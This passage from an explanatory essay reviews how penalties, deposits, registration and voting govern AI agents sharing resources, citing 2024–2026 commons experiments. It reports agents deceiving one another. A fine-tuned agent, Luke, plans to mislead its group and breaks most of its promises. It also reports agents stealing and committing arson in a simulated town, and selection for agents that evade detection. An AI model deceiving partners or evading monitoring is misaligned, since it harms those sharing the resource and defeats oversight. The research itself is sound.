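Even then, the penalty has to affect something the agent is trying to achieve. If its only goal is to finish a job by noon, a fine its operator pays that evening may not change its behavior, but losing access to the cluster would, because it needs the cluster to finish.

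Warnings are harder to justify for an agent that doesn't respond to them. In the earlier example, where the group excluded any user caught twice, a selfish user stopped after an average of 3.3 thefts. An agent that never responds would continue until it was excluded, after an average of 6.7 thefts. Each additional warning would allow another 3.3 on average. Those thefts might still be worth tolerating to protect agents that broke the rule by accident, or to give the operator time to act.

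Johnson's protocol notifies the operator only at the higher penalty levels. There seems to be little reason to wait, since a message is easy to send and the operator may be able to fix the fault before it recurs. But if the operator wanted the extra resources, a message alone won't help, and the group would have to penalize the operator, such as with a fine or the loss of an account.

Penalties can shape a population of agents even if no agent anticipates them, because operators can keep the versions that do best after penalties and developers can train new ones on the results. But this also favours agents that are good at avoiding detection. If a theft brings in 5 and the fine is 20, a version that the group catches three times in ten loses an average of 1 per theft, while a version that it catches one time in ten gains an average of 3. An operator who looks only at the results will keep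 the second version, perhaps without knowing why it does better.

### Returning under a new name

In the earlier example, a user on his last warning could gain 5 by breaking the rule but risked losing a membership worth 200, which gave a deterrent of 0.3 × 0.95 × 200 = 57.

Now suppose an excluded AI agent can return under a new name at a cost of 2. Exclusion no longer costs it 200, because it can get back everything it lost by paying 2. The deterrent falls to at most

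0.3 × 0.95 × 2 = 0.57,

or about 0.6, so the agent steals. The true figure is slightly lower, because the new name also comes with a clean record. On average, the agent steals 6.7 times under each name and gains about 33. It pays 1 for the first fine and 2 for the next name.

Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, model this problem in a market where a good reputation brings an agent more business. At any point, the agent can keep working honestly, or it can steal some of what customers have entrusted to it and start again under a new name. An agent that starts again loses business while it rebuilds its reputation, so cheating may not be worthwhile even if the new name is free. But customers also entrust more to an agent with a better reputation, which gives it more to steal.

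Registering a new name for an AI agent is already very cheap in some places. ERC-8004 is a standard for registering AI agents on blockchains, which are public ledgers that no single organisation controls. Anyone can register an agent, and other users can post reviews of it. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 170,000 registrations on three blockchains by mid-May 2026. Only 3% to 15% of them, depending on the blockchain, had a valid file listing a service that others could use.

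The reviews were also unreliable. The median cost of fabricating or destroying a reputation was 5.5 US cents on one blockchain and less than half a cent on the other two. Xiong and colleagues flagged 59% to 91% of the reviewers as coordinated fakes. Owners can also transfer a registered identity, so an agent with a bad record could presumably acquire an identity with a good one.

An updated version of *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025) reports 530,266 registrations by September 2026 but stresses that a registration is not evidence of a distinct operator. A permanent public record does little for enforcement if the person responsible can abandon it.

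### Deposits, probation and registration

One remedy is to require every agent to pay a deposit, which it loses if the group excludes it. But an agent on its last warning could leave voluntarily, get its deposit back and return under a new name with a clean record. In the earlier example, a clean record was worth 14 more than a record with one offence, so the switch would be well worth the 2 it cost.

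The group can close the loophole by putting newcomers on probation. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026), which proposes a reputation system for researchers, states that a new identity should be worth less than a damaged one. If the group starts every newcomer on its last warning and lets it earn a clean record over time, a deposit of 16 would deter an agent on its last warning, because 0.3 × 0.95 × (16 + 2) is just over 5.

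This protection also burdens honest agents. With a discount factor of 0.95, leaving 16 in a deposit costs an agent about 0.8 a season, or 8% of its income. If the group catches each honest agent breaking a rule by accident once every 50 seasons, a five-season probation would exclude about 10% of honest newcomers, who would also lose their deposits. Similarly, in Gatta and colleagues' model, a larger stake can discourage cheating but makes honest work more expensive.

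The deposit also has to grow with the amount an agent could steal. To deter a theft worth 100, it would have to be about 350, or 35 seasons' income. Better monitoring reduces the deposit needed. If the group caught every theft, a deposit of a little over 3 would deter a theft worth 5. Where logs are complete, easily replaced names may therefore be a manageable problem for small violations.

Newcomers will probably have to face some disadvantage as long as names are easy to replace. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, modelled a large population whose members meet at random, occasionally make mistakes and can change their identities. A good deal of cooperation can survive if newcomers accept poor treatment from established members. They proved that no other stable pattern of behaviour in their model produces significantly more cooperation.

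Newcomers can meet these dues without paying money. The proposed system for researchers has no entry fee, because a fee would exclude people with few resources. An existing member can vouch for a newcomer by staking some of her own reputation, which she loses if the newcomer turns out to be a fake identity or takes part in collusion. She can vouch for only a limited number of people each year, and newcomers can't vouch for anyone during probation. Vouching makes fake identities harder to bring in, but an honest newcomer whom no member knows needs another way to join. An institution can attest to her, or she can prove that she is a real person or earn recognition independently.

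*AgentValve* (2026) limits the damage differently, with a design for payments between agents in which someone who creates more identities doesn't get more total credit from honest agents.

Registration deals with the problem more directly by linking each agent to a person or company, which is much harder to replace than an agent. Chan and colleagues compare this to a car's licence plate. A trusted intermediary could keep the operator's name private and reveal it when someone has a legal claim. An agent's ID could also cover any helper agents it creates, so the agent couldn't avoid a limit by dividing a job among them.

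Registration has risks. Thieves can steal IDs, leaks can expose users, and people who lose their anonymity may be less willing to report wrongdoing. Chan and colleagues also mention a company that certified websites' privacy policies but often checked nothing. One researcher found that websites with its certificate were less trustworthy than those without it. A register of AI agents would be similarly unhelpful if nobody verified the operators.

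### Ostrom's principles as software

*Axiomatisation of Socio-Economic Principles for Self-Organising Institutions* (Pitt, Schaumeier and Artikis, 2012) turns six of Ostrom's eight principles into formal rules that a computer can apply. It leaves out nested enterprises and recognition by the state. The rules specify who may join, how members vote on dividing the resource, and who may report or penalise whom. The monitor must be a member. A member can't request resources for 5 rounds after a first offence, 10 after a second and 15 after a third. Further offences lead to exclusion. A penalised member can appeal, and the appeal succeeds if nobody has reported that member in the previous 30 rounds.

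Pitt and colleagues tested the rules in a simulation with 100 members and 20 outsiders. The supply of the resource rose and fell, and the institution failed if the resource or the membership ran out. In some settings, half the members were willing to take up to 20% more than their allocation. In others, members also made accidental errors. The researchers ran each setting 100 times. The table shows the average total harvest, out of a possible maximum of about 2,002 thousand units.

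| Members | Enforcement | Harvest (thousands) |
|---|---|---|
| All keep the rules | None | 1,987 |
| All keep the rules | Monitor checks 1% of members a round | 1,829 |
| All keep the rules | Monitor checks 10% of members a round | 405 |
| Half may take too much | None | 606 |
| Half may take too much | Monitor checks 1% of members a round | 734 |
| Half may take too much | Monitor checks 10% of members a round | 1,306 |
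| Half may take too much, some make errors | None | 765 |
| Half may take too much, some make errors | Exclusion for the first offence | 1,000 |
| Half may take too much, some make errors | Graduated penalties | 1,537 |
| Half may take too much, some make errors | Graduated penalties and appeals | 1,581 |

When all the members kept the rules, frequent monitoring used up so much of the resource that every institution failed before round 150. This result depends on each check using 50 units, as much as a member typically requested in a round. If checking a log takes almost no resources, a group of AI agents can sustain frequent monitoring even when nearly everyone complies.

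Graduated penalties raised the harvest by half compared with immediate exclusion, which removed many members for accidental errors. Appeals kept more members in the group, but some deliberate offenders also appealed successfully, and a few institutions ran out of the resource early.

Pitt and colleagues' simulation is too limited to support their conclusion that the principles are necessary and sufficient for a lasting electronic institution. Its monitor never made a false report, and excluded members could not rejoin. The researchers also programmed penalised members to reconsider their behaviour, so part of the benefit of graduated penalties was built in. The members were simple programs, and the experiment does not show how agents based on language models would respond.

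Joining such institutions into a larger system, known as nesting, also remains difficult. *Self-Governing Multi-Agent Systems*, a lecture by Pitt and Mertzani (2024), lists it as an unresolved issue, along with conflicts between local rules and those of an outside authority.

Johnson's protocol is a more recent attempt to adapt graduated penalties to AI agents. Its penalties escalate from a warning to rate limits, suspended privileges, and finally a ban, and serious violations count for more than minor ones. New agents have little voting weight and can't review other agents' work until they have built a record.

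The protocol also distinguishes faulty agents from dishonest ones, treating random errors as a sign of a fault and consistent bias as a sign of intent. The group quarantines an agent that appears faulty, which reduces its influence without adding to its record of offences. If the operator doesn't repair the agent in time, it faces the ordinary graduated sanctions. The guards Ostrom described made a similar distinction when they were lenient with a farmer in an emergency. A dishonest agent might try to make its violations look random, but that would probably make them less profitable.

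Johnson simulated the protocol with 100 programmed agents over 500 rounds, running each of two scenarios 30 times. No agent committed enough recorded violations to trigger a penalty, so the simulation provides no evidence about whether the penalties work. The system may have reduced the influence of bad agents before they reached the thresholds, or the thresholds may have been too lenient. The results also list about 3% of honest and faulty agents as wrongly sanctioned in one scenario and 7% in the other, which is hard to reconcile with no penalty having been triggered.

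The other proposals have had even less testing. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* is a research agenda and reports no experiments. *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment* proposes testing AI models inside institutions, because agents that behave well individually can still do harm as a group. Researchers would put different models through repeated commons problems and vary the resource, the mix of agents, who enforces the rules and how an offender can make amends. The paper reports no results, and its conference poster describes its classification of possible institutions as a work in progress.

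## Whether AI agents restrain themselves and pay to punish others

In Pitt and colleagues' simulation, members took too much because the researchers had programmed them to. An agent built on a large language model has no such fixed rule, so how much it takes depends on its training and prompt. Researchers have therefore put these agents into games like those used in laboratory experiments with people, to see whether they limit what they take and whether they give anything up to punish those that don't.

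### Sharing a resource without penalties

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early test called GovSim. In one version, five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month every agent privately decides how much to catch, then learns what the others caught and discusses it with them. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons, so the group can catch 50 tons a month, or 10 tons each, indefinitely. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the fishery collapses. Two other versions, about a shared pasture and a polluted river, use the same arithmetic.

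Piatti and colleagues ran each of 15 models five times in each of the three versions. GPT-4o did best, keeping the resource going for the full 12 months in 8 of its 15 runs. Claude 3 Opus did so in 7 and GPT-4 Turbo in 6, while several smaller models used up the resource in the first month. The agents could not penalize one another, but talking reduced overuse by 21%. Agents also kept the resource going longer when the prompt asked them to consider what would happen if everyone did as they did. This fits Piatti and colleagues' explanation that most of the models failed to think through the long-term effects of their catches.

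Those models are now far out of date, but newer ones can also use up a resource they need. *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which four copies of a model managed electricity for four users with a shared reserve. Each agent had surplus power by day and needed power at night. It could store its surplus, give some to the reserve, draw from the reserve or switch off part of its demand. The researchers prompted each agent to keep its own supply going and warned it that heavy use could reduce the reserve's future capacity. The agents could not communicate, see what the others took or penalise one another.

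The researchers tested GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Grok 4.3 in 180 runs of 24 rounds each, without telling the agents how long a run would last. In the main version, the four agents together needed 11 kilowatt-hours a night from the reserve. When the reserve's maximum regrowth per round was at least 11 kilowatt-hours, all three models preserved it. When the maximum was 10 or 9.17, all three overused it. In the harshest of these conditions, 29 of 30 runs ended with an almost empty reserve. The agents then had to rely on the ordinary grid, and they used at least 93% of their grid power in the second half of the run.

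Restraint would have required each agent to give up less than 5% of what it used in a night. The gap between 11 and 9.17 kilowatt-hours is 1.83, or about 0.46 per agent.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that purely selfish users in the same setting would preserve the reserve if their discount factor were 0.95, because they would need it later. If it were 0.90, they would drain the reserve about as badly as the models did, so selfishness alone doesn't explain the result. The researchers don't conclude that the models actually discount the future that heavily, since poor planning or misunderstanding how the reserve regrows could produce the same behavior. More reasoning effort cut Gemini's average shortfall below the reserve's most productive level from 46% to 10%, but made no clear difference to GPT or Grok.

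If agents really were that impatient, exclusion would deter them less. In the earlier example of a user on his last warning, lowering the discount factor from 0.95 to 0.90 halves the value of membership to 100 and cuts the deterrent from 57 to 27. That is still far more than the 5 he could gain by stealing. An agent that fails to plan is a harder case, because it may not consider the threat at all.

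### Rewarding more than punishing

People often pay to punish free riders even when they gain nothing by it. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents would do the same by adapting an experiment in which people chose between a community with sanctions and one without.

Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. In each round, every agent chose a group, received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into that group's pot. The software multiplied the pot by 1.6 and divided it equally among the group's members. In the group with sanctions, each member could then spend up to 20 further tokens rewarding or punishing the others. Each token spent gave the recipient one token as a reward or took away three as a punishment. The agents could not talk, and the researchers reshuffled the agents' labels every round, so no agent could build a reputation.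 The prompts described the game without giving the agents a goal.

The table shows averages over five runs, except for o1-preview and o3-mini at high effort, which had one run each. A free rider is an agent that put in 5 tokens or fewer.

| Model | Tokens contributed, out of 20 | Chose the group with sanctions | Free riders | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 100% | 0% | 0.06 |
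| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0% | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70% | 30% | 0.88 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0% | 0.71 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 43% | 7% | 0.22 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 51% | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 69% | 0.60 |

The first four conventional models cooperated well, and Llama contributed about as much as people did in the original experiment. But people punished 1.66 times for every reward they gave, while every model rewarded more often than it punished.

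Rewards have an advantage over punishments because a reward only moves a token from one member to another, while each punishment destroys four tokens. GPT-4o used almost no punishment and earned the most, about 48 tokens per agent in each round. At high reasoning effort, o3-mini relied on punishment more than any other model and earned about 37, less than the 40 that agents would have earned if nobody had contributed anything. The o3-mini result comes from a single run, and free riding caused some of the loss.

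However, rewards are a weaker defence than punishment against a free rider. When all seven agents are in one group, an agent that keeps its 20 tokens instead of contributing them gains about 15. If each of the other six spent one token on punishing it, it would lose 18, more than it gained. To make contributing as attractive as free riding, the others would have to offer it about 15 tokens in rewards, and keep paying them for as long as everyone cooperated. A threat of punishment costs nothing if everyone complies.

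The study can't show whether the rewards caused the cooperation, because the agents chose their own groups. Models that tended to contribute may also have tended to join the group with sanctions and reward others there.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues concluded that models trained to reason at length cooperate less. The models they tested have all since been replaced by newer ones, and later evidence suggests that conclusion is too broad. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens, 2026) tested 41 models in six games and found that the versions trained to reason were, on average, no less cooperative.

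One of these games was a commons with an optional punishment stage. Ten agents, in two groups of five, shared a pool of 100 tokens for five rounds. Each agent could take up to 10 tokens, and every token left in the pool was worth 3 to the players as a whole. When the game included the punishment stage, an agent could also spend one token to take two from a member of its own group.

These agents did not become less selfish when they had the option to punish. On a scale from 0 for the best group outcome to 1 for purely selfish play, their behaviour was about 0.05 closer to the selfish end with the option than without it. The design may partly explain this result, since agents could not punish the other group, which drew on the same pool.

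### Punishment that misses its target

Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, looked at whom agents punish, comparing six Qwen 2.5 language models that ranged from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. Groups of four agents played 10 rounds of the public goods game described earlier, with 20 tokens each per round. In one condition, agents could also punish one another anonymously, paying one token to remove three from another agent.

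The option to punish slightly lowered final-round contributions at every model size, by between 0.25 and 2.3 tokens. In the experiments with people that Teo used for comparison, it raised them from 3.0 to 15.2 tokens. Part of this difference arises because the agents had less free riding to correct. Without punishment, people's contributions fell sharply over the ten rounds, while the agents were still contributing between 8 and 16 tokens at the end. But this doesn't explain the whole difference, because most of the models could still have contributed much more.

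At three of the six model sizes, the agents that contributed most received the most punishment. Two other sizes showed little pattern, and the largest model mainly punished low contributors, as people usually do. Revenge, a likely motive when people punish cooperators, does not explain the agents' behaviour, because Teo found almost no relationship between the punishment an agent received in one round and the punishment it gave in the next. Calling the penalty a "fee" or a "deduction" instead of a punishment made no consistent difference.

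The evidence on targeting is fairly weak. Teo treats it as a secondary finding because the pattern changed with model size and wording. His software also recorded a punishment of zero whenever it could not parse an agent's answer, so the agents may have punished more than was recorded. And Qwen 2.5 is an old family of mostly small models. Still, contributions did not rise even when the largest model targeted its punishment sensibly, so correct targeting may not be enough to raise them.

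Dante's dissertation, *Behavior in Silico*, reports a more favourable result. It reconstructs the commons experiment of Ostrom, Walker and Gardner with language-model agents, and Dante reports that the agents reproduced the central results. In the original, people did best when they could talk and agree on their own fines, neither of which was possible in Teo's game. But the original experiment is famous, so its results may have been in the models' training data.

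### Rules the agents write for themselves

Ostrom's villagers usually helped write their own rules, including the penalties. In *Internal vs. External*, Niranjani, Kumar and Tan (2026) compared rules that agents wrote for themselves with rules that an outside program found by trial and error. Both kinds of rules governed six agents running on GPT-OSS-120B.

One of the three settings was a public goods game lasting 40 rounds. Each agent received 10 tokens a round, the software multiplied contributions by 1.5, and an agent could pay one token to take three from another. In the groups that wrote their own rules, agents could propose amendments every ten rounds and adopt them by majority vote. The outside program tested many sets of rules in simulations and kept the ones that worked best.

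The program's rules required agents to contribute all 10 tokens and to spend a token punishing anyone who didn't. With six players, an agent that keeps its 10 tokens gains 7.5, but it loses 15 if the other five each punish it once. Groups under these rules scored 0.47, compared with 0.38 for groups that wrote their own, on a measure that combines productivity, survival and harm and has a maximum of about 0.60.

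Thirty groups wrote their own rules, including 10 that played the public goods game, and none required members to pay to punish one another. Niranjani and colleagues suggest that self-governing groups are reluctant to sanction their own members. Yet one of the agent-written rules they quote sets a 5% penalty for contributing too little, so the agents did not reject penalties altogether. The agents also had a reason not to spend money on punishment, because every ten rounds an overseer removed the player with the least wealth, and paying to punish others increased an agent's risk of removal.

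Villages with paid guards avoided this burden too. What the agents' rules lacked was anyone with the job of collecting the 5%.

The program's rules failed when Niranjani and colleagues lowered the multiplier to 0.75, so that each token in the pot lost a quarter of its value. The rules still made agents contribute everything and punish anyone who refused. Groups under these rules now did worst, scoring 0.48, compared with 0.54 for groups that wrote their own rules and 0.51 for groups with no rules. Agents that could see the new multiplier and amend their rules avoided much of the waste. This supports giving users a say in the rules, even if someone else designs the first version.

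In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, a paper for a 2026 conference on multi-agent systems, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues also let agents vote on rules. The agents fished from a shared stock without knowing the formula that linked their effort to their rewards, which made it harder to rely on familiar strategies. In each round an agent could pay to punish another, learn how its peers were doing, propose a fishing rule and vote on the proposals. The researchers tested seven models, with ten runs per condition and a limit of 50 rounds.

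When fish grew back quickly, DeepSeek-R1 often lasted almost all 50 rounds, while Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o lasted about 30. When fish grew back slowly, the smaller models tended to collapse early whether they started with selfish or altruistic prompts.

Gupta and colleagues then removed parts of the system. Groups that could neither vote nor learn from their peers lasted about 16 rounds on average, against 21 in the comparison groups. Voting was often enough on its own, and groups that started out selfish sometimes did better with voting alone than with voting and peer learning together. Learning from successful peers can backfire because the agent currently doing best may be overfishing.

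None of these tests ran the groups of language-model agents without punishment, so its effect on those agents is still unclear. Gupta and colleagues found that cooperation faded soon after they switched punishment off, but they tested this in groups of ten simple programs that followed fixed formulas.

### Contracts, mediators and reputations

Groups can also encourage cooperation without requiring anyone to give up resources to punish others. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of doing this in four games, including the prisoner's dilemma and a three-player public goods game. It tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, and had different models play one another. The prompts told each agent to maximise its own points.

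When the agents played only once without such help, the newer models nearly always chose the selfish action, with or without extended reasoning. The table shows how much each arrangement helped, on a scale where 0 is what players earn if everyone is selfish and 1 is what they earn if everyone cooperates. For the last column, the researchers simulated a population in which users gradually switched to the models that earned the most.

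| Arrangement | How it works | Average score | Score after users switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Agents play once | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | The same agents meet again, with an 80% chance of each further round | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Simple reputation | Partners change, but agents see a new partner's recent actions | 0.32 | Not measured |
| Detailed reputation | Agents also see how earlier partners had behaved | 0.23 | Not measured |
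| Mediation | Agents can let a mediator with a published plan act for them | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | Agents agree in advance on payments that depend on what each one does | 0.80 | 1.00 |

In the prisoner's dilemma that Tewolde and colleagues used, both players earn 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they are both selfish. If only one is selfish, that player earns 3 and the other earns nothing. If they sign a contract under which a selfish player pays the other 1.5, each player earns more by cooperating, whatever the other does. With a cooperative partner, an agent now earns 2 by cooperating and 1.5 by being selfish. With a selfish partner, it earns 1.5 by cooperating and only 1 by being selfish, since the two players' payments then cancel out.

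The benchmark did not let agents pay to punish others, so it can't show whether contracts work better than punishment. But the contract in this example closely resembles a fine that the players agree on beforehand. The fine compensates the victim, so the group as a whole loses nothing when someone pays it. The contract also removes the second-order free-rider problem, because nobody has to volunteer to punish.

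That is possible only because the game carries out every contract automatically. Outside a game, someone would have to check what each agent did and make sure it paid, which would again require logs, deposits and identifiable operators. Mediation similarly depends on a mediator that follows its published plan. Repetition needs less infrastructure and worked almost as well once the population had adjusted, but the agents have to keep meeting the same partners.

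Reputation worked poorly, which is a concern for any system that relies on public records. Agents usually behaved selfishly towards a partner that had been selfish in the previous round, which is a form of punishment. But they also cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record, so an agent had little to gain from a good record. More information made the results worse, perhaps because the models had trouble using long histories.

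### How well games predict other behaviour

The same model can behave very differently in two similar games. GPT-4o never free-rode in Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' experiment, but did so about 80% of the time in Tewolde and colleagues' public goods game. The first game lasted 15 rounds and included rewards, and the agents had no assigned goal. The second lasted one round, and the agents were instructed to maximise their own points. An operator's instructions could make just as much difference to a deployed agent, so it makes little sense to call a model cooperative without saying what it was instructed to do.

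Models' familiarity with the games may also distort the results. Teo's largest model contributed more when the prompt said the game had no fixed end, as theory predicts. But when the prompt announced the final round, it almost always contributed as usual, even though there were no later rounds to influence. He concludes that the model was recalling how people play such games instead of working out what to do. If so, its behaviour in a public goods game may be a poor guide to how it would use a shared allowance of API calls, which it might not recognise as the same problem.

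Some findings, however, hold up when the details of the experiment change. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues varied the payoffs and rewrote the prompt as a story, and the contrast between Llama 3.3 and o1-mini largely remained. Models from three developers drained the energy reserve under the same conditions.

Kumar and colleagues tested more directly whether games predict behaviour elsewhere. They had teams of agents from their 41 models analyse data and write scientific reports while drawing on a shared budget. They then compared this work with the models' behaviour in the games, controlling for model size and scores on standard benchmarks. In one game, agents took tokens from a shared pool to improve their own part of a joint product. Models that took more tokens in this game wrote reports that were less accurate, less complete and of lower quality.

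Other links were harder to interpret. Models that took more in the ordinary commons game wrote reports that were less accurate but scored higher on quality. When the game included punishment, models that took more wrote reports that were more accurate but scored lower on quality. Kumar and colleagues used 11 characteristics of only 41 models to predict the results, so some of these links may be due to chance. The teams also shared a task, whereas agents from rival companies might have little interest in one another's success.

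Games are still a quick way to screen models before more realistic tests. Kumar and colleagues' six games took about a minute and a half to run, compared with ten minutes for a single scientific report. But games limit how an agent can try to get more. A player in a commons game can ask for too many tokens, but it can't alter the accounts or come back under a new name. The agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations, by contrast, found a channel that nobody had meant them to have.

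## Which penalties stop an AI agent that keeps taking too much

In most of these games, every agent had the same instructions and none was particularly hostile to the others. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) tested a group with one antisocial agent. They trained a copy of Qwen3-32B on thousands of invented documents saying that people who use AI chatbots are mostly out to exploit others, then put it in GovSim's fishery with four agents running on the original model.

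The lake was the one described earlier, where five agents can each take 10 tons a month indefinitely. Groups with only the original model always lasted the full twelve months. None of the 15 groups with an antisocial member did, lasting 3.7 months on average. The extra training alone doesn't explain this, because 14 of 15 groups lasted the full twelve months when that member had instead been trained on documents about people who use AI to help others.

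The antisocial agent took an average of 23.3 tons in the first month, while the others took 10. The others could object but had no way to penalise it. In every run, it privately planned in its first month to mislead them, and it broke 82% of its promises to limit its next catch. In one run, an agent, Luke, took 30 tons and then agreed to a limit of 10. It planned to take 12 the next month, reasoning that the excess "can be easily explained away", and apologised when the others complained. It did much the same in the third month. In the fourth month, it took 15 of the last 30 tons, and the fishery collapsed.

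Talking worked in Ostrom, Walker and Gardner's laboratory commons because most players kept their promises. With Luke, talking mainly gave the offender time to keep taking too much.

Luke also did poorly at its assigned goal of maximising its long-term income from fishing. It caught about 69 tons in four months, but would have caught 120 tons by taking 10 tons a month for a year. Exclusion takes away future catches, so the threat of it would do little to deter an agent that already gives them up.

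### Returning the catch

*Restitution Over Deterrence*, a 2026 ICML paper, compares several remedies for this problem. When one greedy outsider joined a fishery of language-model agents, the stock fell to zero within two or three rounds despite social pressure. Two Claude models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.5, partly restrained the outsider just by talking to it. Persuasion can therefore help, but its effect depends on both the agent using it and the agent it is used on.

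A formal penalty was more reliable. When a majority vote could immediately return the offender's catch to the lake, results were 2.7 to 4.3 times better across four model families. Expelling the outsider or returning its catch later worked less well.

The way fish reproduce in GovSim suggests that returning an excess catch restores the lake faster than expelling the agent that took it. Suppose an outsider takes 50 tons from a full lake and the other four agents take 10 each. The 10 tons that remain double to 20. If the group then expels the outsider, the others would still have to stop fishing for three months to refill the lake. Putting the 50 tons back before the fish breed would refill it by the next month.

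Restitution protects the stock even if the outsider doesn't care about losing its catch. Whether it also deters depends on how much the group takes back. Suppose an agent may take 10 tons but takes *t*, and the group notices with probability *p*. If the group then takes back the whole catch, the agent can expect to keep (1 − *p*)*t*. It does better by respecting the limit when

*p* > 1 − 10/*t*.

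If the group confiscates the whole catch whenever it notices overfishing, it has to notice more than 80% of the time to deter an agent with a 10-ton quota from catching 50 tons. If it takes back only the excess, the agent always keeps at least its 10 tons, so it loses nothing by overfishing.

The group also has to detect a theft while there is still something to return. In GovSim every catch becomes public, but a group that detected only three thefts in ten, as in the earlier example, would recover only what was taken in those three. An agent can't return computing time it has already used, so the group could only deduct the same amount from its future allowance, which resembles the delayed restitution that worked less well.

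### Voting to remove a member

If a group decides such cases by vote, its members must be willing to act against one of their own. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let five agents write the rules of the GovSim fishery as short computer programs. Software tested each proposal, the agents voted on it, and the software carried out any rule that won a majority. A rule could limit catches, move savings between agents or remove a member permanently. Each agent needed 7 tons a round and starved if its savings could not cover a shortfall.

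Rehm ran each of eight models five times in every condition. The table shows how often a group completed all 12 rounds without anyone starving. Five agents needed 35 tons a round.

| Sustainable catch per round | Without rule-making | With rule-making |
|---|---|---|
| 50 tons | 52.5% | 75% |
| Falls from 50 to 32.5 tons | 5% | 5% |
| Falls from 50 to 28 tons | 0% | 2.5% |

Rule-making seemed to help when fish were abundant, but the gain could be due to chance, since correcting for the six comparisons raises the p-value from .035 to .211. When fish were scarce, rule-making hardly changed survival.

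The agents made 2,171 valid proposals in these runs. Of these, 16.9% would have immediately removed a named agent. Only 1.6% of those removal proposals passed, compared with 35.4% of proposals to limit catches.

This is weak evidence of a reluctance to punish, because there was hardly anyone to punish. GovSim normally measures overuse by counting catches in which one agent takes more than the whole group's sustainable catch, and these never exceeded about 1% of catches. Removal mostly served to cut demand. When the lake could supply only 28 tons, it could feed four agents, so removing any one agent would have helped, however well it had behaved. Many of the proposals were also drastic. Under these conditions, 91 of the 118 proposals that named the agents to be removed would have removed at least two at once, often including the agent that proposed it.

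In a separate test, Rehm showed agents a proposal to remove a member and varied the accompanying information. One version said that removal required a documented violation, public evidence and an earlier warning, none of which the proposal had. This lowered support for removing another agent by 28 percentage points, compared with only 10 points when voters were told that the removed agent would not survive. The agents therefore took a stated procedure seriously, including the requirement to warn before excluding, which is the core of Ostrom's ladder.

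Timing mattered even more. The same removal rule passed 8% of the time when it would immediately remove a named agent, and 55% of the time when it would apply only in a future crisis. Most voters mentioned the removal when they explained their votes, so they had not overlooked it. A group of agents may find it easier to adopt a rule for excluding offenders before any agent has offended.

Most of the rules that passed under abundance limited catches. By default, the software took back anything an agent caught above its limit. If rule-making did help, this automatic restitution may have been part of the reason, and it never required the agents to vote against an individual.

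### Penalties and blocking in a simulated town

Agents in the fisheries can misbehave in only one way. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) placed ten agents in a simulated town for 15 days, where they could work, vote, make friends and transfer credits, but also steal, punch one another and burn down buildings. The town's rules prohibited these last three, along with deception and hoarding resources.

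The outcome depended heavily on the model. Ten agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 committed no crimes and all survived. With Grok 4.1 Fast, crimes mounted quickly and every agent was dead within four days. More crime did not always mean more deaths. Ten Gemini 3 Flash agents survived even though their crimes kept accumulating, while ten GPT-5-mini agents died with little crime. Agents could report a crime, but reports had no effect.

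*Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) rebuilt the town to see what enforcement would change. The original software was not public, so the researchers worked from the published prompts, rules and logs. Their version, CoordX World, had ten agents running on a newer Grok model for two or three simulated days. They chose Grok because its town had fared worst.

In Study 1, software checked every action before it took effect and blocked any attempt to punch, intimidate, steal or commit arson. The three towns with this protection had no crimes, compared with an average of 12 in towns without enforcement. One of the protected towns still collapsed because its agents ran out of energy. In other towns, the software kept a signed record of every action, but nobody used it for enforcement. These towns averaged about nine crimes and were no more stable than the towns without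 a record.

Studies 2 and 3 compared blocking with penalties after the fact. A victim or witness could report a crime, and the offender lost Influence, a measure of standing that affected its pay, if the report held up. Agents in Study 2 had to walk to the police station to report, which few did, so Study 3 let them report from anywhere. One agent, Anchor, committed most of the crimes. Each row of the table totals five runs, which lasted three simulated days in Study 2 and two in Study 3.

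| Study | Response to crime | Crimes by Anchor | Crimes by the other nine | Reports | Reports proven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | None | 152 | 39 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | Penalty, witness evidence | 249 | 18 | 43 | 17 |
| 2 | Penalty, signed record | 251 | 9 | 11 | 11 |
| 2 | Blocked in advance | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Penalty, witness evidence | 126 | 28 | 50 | 21 |
| 3 | Penalty, signed record | 107 | 11 | 39 | 36 |

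In Study 3, the signed record raised the share of reports proven from 42% to 92%, but the researchers built much of that gap into the design. The software decided at random whether witness evidence was good enough, using the rates at which police in New South Wales, Australia, take legal action over similar crimes. With the signed record, it upheld every report that matched an actual crime. The agents' reactions are more informative.

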